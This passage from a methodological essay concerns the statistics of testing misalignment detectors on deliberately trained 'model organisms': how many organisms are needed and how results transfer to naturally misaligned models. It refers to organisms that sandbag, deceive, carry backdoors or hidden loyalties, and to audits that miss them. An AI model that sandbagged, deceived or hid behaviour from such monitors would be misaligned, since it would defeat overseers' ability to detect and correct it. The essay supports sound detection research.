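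Leaving out one organism at a time may not expose this fault. Suppose all eight organisms share a recipe and the honest transcripts come from the untouched base model. The held-out organism still has the recipe's marks, so a detector that recognises them gets a high AUROC in every fold. The eight successes have one cause, and $\rho$ is close to 1. The same marks make the organism look familiar, so the novelty flag probably doesn't fire. The study would record eight cases of justified reliance on a detector that could miss any model that became misaligned in another way.

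Lin and colleagues recommend testing on pairs of texts from the same model, and running the detector on honest texts from different models as a baseline. In a detector study, that baseline would compare an organism's honest transcripts with those of the base model. An AUROC near 0.5 is reassuring, but at 0.9 the detector is mostly detecting the training. They also advise controlling for whether answers are correct, because they found that monitoring by a trusted model confused wrong answers with suspicious ones. Detection can still work without the shortcut, since their own method, which checks a model's consistency across contexts, caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate.

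### From planted to natural misalignment

Independent, correctly labelled organisms would still be a convenience sample, made up of whatever researchers know how to train. A simple equation shows what this means for an interval. Let the detector's AUROC on a model that became misaligned without anyone planting the fault be

$$A_{\text{natural}}=\mu+\delta+b$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over organisms, $b$ is the variation from one model to another, and $\delta$ is the average difference between natural and planted cases. Adding organisms improves the estimate of $\mu$ but gives no direct information about $\delta$. In the invented example, the interval for $\mu$ is 0.75 to 0.95, so if $\delta$ were −0.2, the detector's mean AUROC on natural cases would probably lie between 0.55 and 0.75.

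Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception, such as an opossum playing dead, from deception that an agent chooses for its effect on someone's beliefs, such as a bluff at poker. Many model organisms may have only the first kind, and a detector that works on one kind may not work on the other. They argue that without confirmed examples of strategic deception, nobody can test whether detectors generalise, though they don't predict that detectors will fail to. Cooney and colleagues add that their organisms learned by imitating a model that was following a prompt, whereas natural lying could emerge at any stage of training and leave different traces inside the model.

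The usual reply is that variety makes the step more credible, because a detector that works on organisms with many behaviours, recipes and base models is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, chose their 12 test models on this principle. The models come from several base families, and their hidden behaviours come from several kinds of training, including poisoned human feedback and reinforcement learning. However, four of the 12 are backdoors that the team trained with the same method on the same base model.

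The reply holds for the features that researchers vary, provided the results stay similar across the variations. In AuditBench, the results depended on whether a model acquired a behaviour from documents or transcripts, with success rates of about 85% and 31% for the two. If we treat natural misalignment as a third way of acquiring a behaviour, the 95% prediction interval for its success rate, based on those two rates, runs from 0% to 100%. Varying the recipe was useful because it revealed a dependence that a uniform set would have hidden, but that dependence is also a reason for caution about extending the results to natural misalignment. A large vaccine trial is persuasive because its volunteers are so varied, but the comparison is limited because they also come from the population that will receive the vaccine, whereas organisms don't come from the population of naturally misaligned models.

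Despite the sceptical argument, organisms and other artificial data do provide some evidence about natural cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on a largely artificial dataset, then tested them on falsehoods that no experimenter had planted, using six Chinese models' answers to 90 politically sensitive questions. The probes' AUROCs were at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The test was easier than it could have been, because the researchers kept only answers that a judge model rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of them. Five of the six models also belong to the Qwen family. Even so, the result is direct evidence about the step from artificial data to natural cases, which no interval over organisms covers. More tests on unplanted behaviour would be more useful than further variants of the same planted behaviours.

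Generalizing from model organisms to models that became misaligned during ordinary training is harder for a novelty flag than for a detector, because both the detector's failure and the organism's unusualness have to carry over. Narrow fine-tuning leaves marks that can make an organism look novel, and a model misaligned by ordinary training may not have them. A flag that caught every organism on which the detector failed could therefore miss such a model even when the detector fails on it.

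## How many organisms does a meaningful claim need, and what can be claimed with fewer?

Eight organisms leave most claims about a detector or a flag undecided. The number that would settle a claim depends on what it says:

| Claim | Organisms needed | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate of the detector's mean AUROC is within ±0.05 | About 24 | AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.12 |
| The detector's mean AUROC is above 0.80 | About 48 | The true mean is 0.85, the standard deviation 0.12 |
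| Flag rate and detector AUROC are correlated | 14, 30 or 85 | The true correlation has a size of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 |
| The flag catches at least 90% of detector failures | About 87 | The detector fails on a third of organisms and the flag misses none |
| The next organism's AUROC has a 95% chance of exceeding a stated bound | 19 | None about the shape of the distribution |

The second and third rows give the number of organisms needed for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. All five rows assume independent organisms and ignore the correlation between folds. If either assumption fails, the study usually needs more organisms.

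### Means and correlations

For a 95% interval of half-width $w$ around the mean, the number of organisms has to satisfy

$$k\ \ge\ \left(\frac{t_{k-1}\,s}{w}\right)^2$$

The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ depends on $k$, so the researcher tries values of $k$ until one fits. With a standard deviation of 0.12, 24 organisms give a half-width of 0.051 and 25 bring it just under 0.05. Eight give 0.10, so halving the width takes about three times as many organisms. Even with 25, the observed standard deviation would by chance be larger than 0.12 in nearly half of all studies, making the interval wider. Thirty organisms give an 80% chance of a half-width no larger than 0.05.

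An interval of ±0.05 is still too wide to show reliably that the mean exceeds the failure threshold of 0.80. If the true mean is 0.85, the estimate falls below 0.85 about half of the time, and the interval then usually includes 0.80. For an 80% chance of excluding it, the researcher needs roughly

$$\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\times0.12}{0.05}\right)^2+2\approx47.2$$

organisms, or 48. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the 0.84 sets the power, and the 2 allows for estimating the standard deviation.

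These numbers rise quickly when the results are not independent. With the Nadeau–Bengio correction for shared training organisms, an interval of ±0.05 requires 48 organisms instead of 25. If the organisms instead come in families of four with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, the effective number of organisms is 40% of the count, so the same interval requires 63.

For a correlation of size $r$, the online calculator *Total sample size required to determine whether a correlation coefficient differs* uses a formula from a medical textbook:

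$$k=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{C}\right)^2+3,\qquad C=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

A correlation of 0.7 has $C=0.867$, so detecting it requires 13.4 organisms, which rounds up to 14. A correlation of 0.5 requires 30 (29.01 rounded up), and 0.3 requires 85. A study with eight organisms has only a 49% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7. The smallest correlation detectable with 80% power is 0.85 with eight organisms and 0.67 with 15.

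A finished study can report this smallest detectable correlation. *Multimodal Physiological Responses During Sentence Recognition at Individualized Speech-in-Noise Thresholds*, a hearing study, reports it for each of its groups, and the value for a group of 12 is 0.73. The study avoids the common alternative of computing power from the observed correlation, because that power follows from the p-value and adds no evidence.

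Published effects tend to be inflated, so the planned correlation shouldn't simply be copied from an earlier study. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend planning for the smallest effect that would matter. In an example where they had no better way to choose that effect, they reduced the published effects by 15%. Reducing a correlation of 0.7 by 15% raises the number of organisms needed from 14 to 20.

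### How many failures a flag has to catch

Aerospace engineers have a standard test for a similar problem. An inspector of flight hardware may have to show, with 95% confidence, that they find at least 90% of cracks of a critical size. ASTM's *Quantifying Probability of Detection (POD) Using the Binomial Distribution* describes the test. The inspector gets 29 independent chances to find a crack and must find all 29 to pass. An inspector who finds exactly 90% of cracks would pass with probability $0.9^{29}=0.047$, just under 5%. With 28 cracks the probability would be 0.052, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

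The same calculation applies to a flag, with organisms on which the detector fails in place of cracks:

| Flag sensitivity to show | Failing organisms, no miss | Failing organisms, one miss | All organisms, no miss, if a third fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 | 42 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 87 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 177 |

These are one-sided bounds. The exact two-sided intervals used earlier for 3 out of 3 are stricter and would require 36 failures for 90%, not 29.

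A researcher doesn't know in advance how many organisms the detector will fail on. If it has a one in three chance of failing on each, 87 organisms give at least 29 failures only about half the time, and a 90% chance of that many takes about 105. The organisms on which the detector works can also be used to measure false alarms. With 58 of them and at most one false alarm, the researcher could show that the false alarm rate is below 10%.

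A good flag can easily fail this test. A flag with a true sensitivity of 95% catches all 29 organisms only 23% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a flag needs a sensitivity above 99%. If the test instead uses 46 organisms and allows one miss, the flag with 95% sensitivity passes 32% of the time.

ASTM also lets an inspector who misses one of the first 29 cracks try 17 more and pass by finding them all, for a total of 45 out of 46. This weakens the guarantee, because an inspector with a true detection rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing at the first stage and a 2.5% chance of passing at the second, or 7.2% in total. A researcher should therefore decide whether to use 29 or 46 failures before testing the flag.

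The test also requires every trial to have the same chance of success, which engineers arrange by using cracks of one type and size. Planted behaviours vary much more than such cracks do. The calculation still works if the organisms are random draws from one population, but the 90% is then an average over that population, so a flag could meet it and still miss most failures of one rare kind.

Engineers can't always get 29 flawed specimens either. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) gives NASA engineers a method for as few as ten. The method uses the strength of each signal instead of only counting hits and misses. It computes $\bar y-k_1 s$ from the mean signal $\bar y$ and standard deviation $s$, where $k_1$ is chosen so that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of signals are stronger than the result.

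$k_1$ is about 2.36 for ten specimens. Suppose ten failing organisms had flag rates with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The bound would be 0.35, above the flag's threshold of 0.30, so ten organisms would support the claim that otherwise takes 29 organisms. With three failures, as in the invented example, $k_1$ is about 6.2 and the bound is below zero.

The saving depends on the signals being normally distributed, which ten specimens can't confirm. For evidence of normality, Koshti and colleagues therefore rely on the physics of the inspection method and on larger earlier data sets, and they consider their method invalid if there is any reason to doubt it. Nobody has comparable knowledge about flag rates. Koshti and colleagues also don't allow engineers to reach the required number by measuring the same flawed specimens again, which would be like counting more transcripts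 from the same organisms as new organisms.

### Simulating the whole study

Formulas become unreliable when organisms are related, folds share training data and the analysis has several steps. A researcher can instead simulate the study many times and count how often it succeeds. Kumle and colleagues describe three steps: simulate data sets, analyse each one, and calculate the share with a significant result. *Empirical Power and Sample Size Calculations for Cluster-Randomized and Cluster-Randomized Crossover Studies* uses the same approach for medical trials with grouped patients. If 800 of 1,000 simulated trials correctly reject the hypothesis of no effect, the power is 80%. For a detector study, the procedure could be:

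1. Choose the number of organisms and families, the mean and spread of the AUROCs, the share of organisms on which the detector fails, the correlation within families, and how often the flag fires on failures and on other organisms.
2. Simulate transcripts for each organism, using those choices.
3. Run the complete analysis, including leave-one-organism-out training, the thresholds and the final test or interval.
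4. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often the result supports the claim.
5. Repeat it with a useless flag, which should produce a significant result no more than 5% of the time.
6. Change the number of organisms until the power is high enough.

The simulated data have to be something a detector can learn from, or the simulation will leave out the correlation between folds. One simple choice is to give each transcript a list of simulated activations with random noise of variance 1. The misaligned transcripts of organism $i$ in family $g$ are then shifted by

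$$d_i=d_0+u_g+v_i$$

where $d_0$ is common to all organisms, $u_g$ to one family, and $v_i$ belongs to one organism. A linear probe with weights $w$ has an AUROC on that organism of

$$A_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top d_i}{\sqrt2\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A larger $d_0$ raises the mean AUROC, while $u_g$ and $v_i$ control relatedness and spread. Because the probes in different folds learn from mostly the same organisms, their errors are correlated without any further assumption.

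The chance of detecting a relation between the flag and detector failure can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose the organisms are independent, the detector fails on each with probability one third, and the flag fires on 90% of failures and 20% of other organisms. Fisher's one-sided test then has a 20% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05 with eight organisms and a 70% chance with 15. The chance with 15 organisms depends heavily on the number of failures, and is 80% with five, 60% with three and 19% with two. Showing that a flag has some relation to failure therefore takes far fewer organisms than showing that it catches 90% of failures.

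The fifth step can reveal a faulty analysis. Suppose the 15 organisms are really five behaviours, each built three times with identical results, and a useless flag fires on 40% of behaviours. Fisher's test then gives a significant result 16% of the time if it treats the 15 organisms as independent. Counting each behaviour once would remove these false positives, but with only five behaviours no result could be significant at the 5% level.

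The main drawback is computing time. A thousand simulated studies of 15 organisms require 15,000 rounds of training, which is easy for a linear probe but not for a large guard model. For hierarchical Bayesian models, Riha and colleagues found that a normal approximation to each group's own parameters, combined with reweighting, was often the fastest shortcut, though it can be biased. The results also depend on the numbers chosen in the first step, and the spread between organisms is the hardest of these to know.

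### Why a pilot of five is a poor guide

A researcher might build five organisms first and use their standard deviation to plan the rest. If AUROCs are normally distributed with a true standard deviation $\sigma$, the pilot's estimate $s$ follows

$$\frac{(k-1)s^2}{\sigma^2}\sim\chi^2_{k-1}$$

If the true standard deviation is 0.12, 95% of pilots with five organisms give an estimate between 0.04 and 0.20. Someone planning for an interval of ±0.05 would conclude that six organisms are enough if the pilot gave 0.04, but that 64 are needed if it gave 0.20. The pilot also has a 59% chance of underestimating the standard deviation.

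Clinical researchers often have this problem. Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, cite a review in which published trials had underestimated the variation in 80% of reported outcomes, and a quarter of the trials would have needed five times as many patients. In their simulations, the standard deviation was still noticeably uncertain even with large pilots, and they recommend a pilot of at least 70 participants. *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning* warns that researchers with similar pilots can receive very different recommendations, and tests this by simulating 100 researchers who draw pilots from the same population.

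Whitehead, Julious and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial*, discuss a correction that replaces the pilot's variance with an upper confidence limit:

$$s^2_{\text{plan}}=\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.2,\,k-1}}\,s^2$$

Here $\chi^2_{0.2,\,k-1}$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom falls below 20% of the time, so the corrected variance is at least as large as the true variance in 80% of pilots. For a pilot of five organisms, the correction multiplies the variance by 2.4. This raises a pilot standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.19 and the planned number of organisms from 25 to 57. For a pilot of 15, the multiplier is 1.5 and the planned number rises only to 36.

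In a clinical trial, a larger pilot uses more patients who usually don't count towards the main result. Whitehead and colleagues look for the pilot size that minimises the total number of patients across the pilot and the main trial. A detector study can keep its pilot organisms in the main sample. Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, recommends adding new cases to the pilot sample rather than replacing it. For organisms this is reasonable if the researcher uses the pilot only to decide how many more to build, and doesn't change the detector or the thresholds.

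Yousef acknowledges that pilot estimates can be very uncertain but thinks it unwise to plan without one. Published results are a second source of estimates. Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight organisms had a standard deviation of 0.11, so if a pilot gave 0.04, there would be reason to suspect that the lower figure came from luck or from organisms that are too alike.

### A guarantee for the next organism

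Conformal prediction assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, only that the organisms are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Because it assumes so little, it needs a minimum number of organisms.

Suppose a fixed detector has been tested on $k$ organisms and will be used on one more. If all $k+1$ are exchangeable and no two AUROCs are equal, each organism has the same chance of scoring lowest. The next one therefore falls below all the others with probability $1/(k+1)$. The lowest AUROC so far is a valid lower bound for the next with probability

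$$1-\frac{1}{k+1}=\frac{k}{k+1}$$

It takes $k=19$ organisms for the lowest observed AUROC to be a valid lower bound on the next organism's AUROC with 95% probability. With fewer, the only bound with a 95% guarantee is 0, which every AUROC satisfies. With eight, the lowest AUROC is a valid bound with a probability of only 8/9, or 89%. A 95% range with both a lower and an upper bound takes 39 organisms, because the next AUROC could fall outside at either end.

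More transcripts don't change this. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends conformal prediction to grouped data, such as pupils in classrooms, to predict one observation from a new group. The method gives each of the $k$ known groups a total weight of $1/(k+1)$, divided equally among its observations. It gives the remaining $1/(k+1)$ to an infinitely bad score, which stands for the new group. A group with 5,000 transcripts therefore counts as much as a group with five, and a finite 95% bound still requires 19 groups.

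Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, reach nearly the same limits by drawing one observation at random from each group. Their two-sided rank-based method needs 39 groups at the 95% level. They also tried averaging the groups' distributions, which gives a finite interval for any number of groups but has no guarantee for small samples. In their main simulations of 90% intervals, this method covered too few new observations when there were 35 groups or fewer.

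The 19 organisms can't include any that trained the detector, so if a detector needs seven for training, the total is 26. A detector trained only on other data, such as instructed lies, needs only the 19. Instead of keeping training and test organisms separate, the researcher could use the jackknife+, which leaves out each organism once and which Lee and colleagues adapt to groups. But Dunn and colleagues point out that its guarantee is weaker, since intervals built for 95% coverage are only guaranteed to reach 90%. Guaranteeing 95% would mean building them for 97.5%, which takes 39 organisms.

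*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use a few observations from the new group itself. With 20 labelled transcripts from the new model and 40 from each reference organism, the method would need 14 reference organisms for a finite 95% bound. That bound is for the next transcript, not the model's AUROC. A developer checking an unfamiliar model for misalignment also has no labelled examples of its misbehaviour.

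The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 organisms researchers might have built, and for some sets the lowest AUROC will be a poor bound. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of new organisms exceed the lowest value in this particular set, a researcher needs $k$ organisms with $0.95^k\le0.05$, which means at least 59. Exchangeability is also a strong assumption, and it fails if the next model became misaligned in a way that makes it systematically different from the planted ones.

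### What a handful can do

If a developer claims that the flag always fires when the detector fails, one organism with an unflagged failure is enough to refute the claim. A few organisms can also give strong evidence against a high sensitivity. If the flag's true sensitivity were 90%, it would miss two or more of three failures only 2.8% of the time. Because these conclusions rest on one or two organisms, the belief labels for those organisms have to be right, and each organism needs enough transcripts to show that its AUROC and flag rate are clearly on one side of the thresholds. A counterexample shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are.

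A stated prior lets a researcher draw a conclusion about a rate from very few cases. With the uniform prior that Bowyer and colleagues use, catching three failures out of three raises the probability that the flag's sensitivity is at least 90% from 10% to $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. With a more optimistic prior, equivalent to the uniform prior plus eight earlier catches, the same data raise that probability from 61% to 72%, so most of the final figure comes from the prior. Readers who don't share the prior have no reason to accept the conclusion, so the researcher should report the probability both before and after the data.

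Researchers can get more failures from the same number of organisms by building ones that the detector is likely to miss. If this raises the share of failures from a third to two thirds, 29 failures take about 44 organisms instead of 87. AuditBench offers some guidance on which organisms are hard to catch. Besides the large gap between transcript-trained and document-trained models, it found that organisms were harder to audit when their training against confession included penalties for confessing. Ordinary conversation easily revealed flattery and self-promotion, but it often failed to reveal secret loyalty or a bias towards praising Anthropic's researchers.

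However, a probe may do well on an organism that is hard for an agent. The axial probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues did about as well on an organism that flatters Anthropic researchers as on one that promotes itself. A pilot with the detector itself would be a better guide.

If researchers choose organisms on which the detector is likely to fail, its failure rate can't be used as an estimate for new models, and neither can its failure rate on unflagged organisms. For example, if a flag fires on 90% of failures and 20% of other organisms, and the detector fails on a third of all organisms, it fails on 6% of the unflagged ones. If the researchers' choices raise that share from a third to two thirds, it fails on 20% of the unflagged ones. The flag's sensitivity avoids this bias only if the chosen failures are no more unusual than other failures. An organism made difficult for the detector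 by a bizarre behaviour may also be especially easy to flag.

Fixing every threshold in advance uses up no organisms and keeps the p-values valid. But a threshold could be badly chosen, such as a failure threshold so low that no organism falls below it. A small pilot or published results can help set sensible thresholds.

A small study should also report every organism separately, with its behaviour, training recipe, base model, AUROC, flag rate and belief check. Others can then recompute the intervals, remove an organism they distrust or combine the results with their own. These details fit in a small table, but readers may see patterns in it that are due to chance. Suppose the table lists ten unrelated yes-or-no features, each true of four of the eight organisms. There is a 52% chance that at least one is true of all three failures by luck.

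The only way to get more information without building more organisms is to pool existing ones from different laboratories. Suppose results on organisms from the same laboratory have a correlation of 0.2. Forty organisms from one laboratory then give as much information as 4.5 independent ones, while eight from each of five laboratories give as much as 16.7. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and code, so other groups can already test detectors on the models.

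Pooling requires the laboratories to agree on what counts as a failure and a valid belief, and to share either model weights or the detector so that they can run the same detector on every organism. Public organisms also become less useful over time. Yousef warns that a test set becomes part of the training data once developers modify an algorithm after seeing its results on that set. Laboratories that pool their organisms would therefore need to keep some private for later tests.
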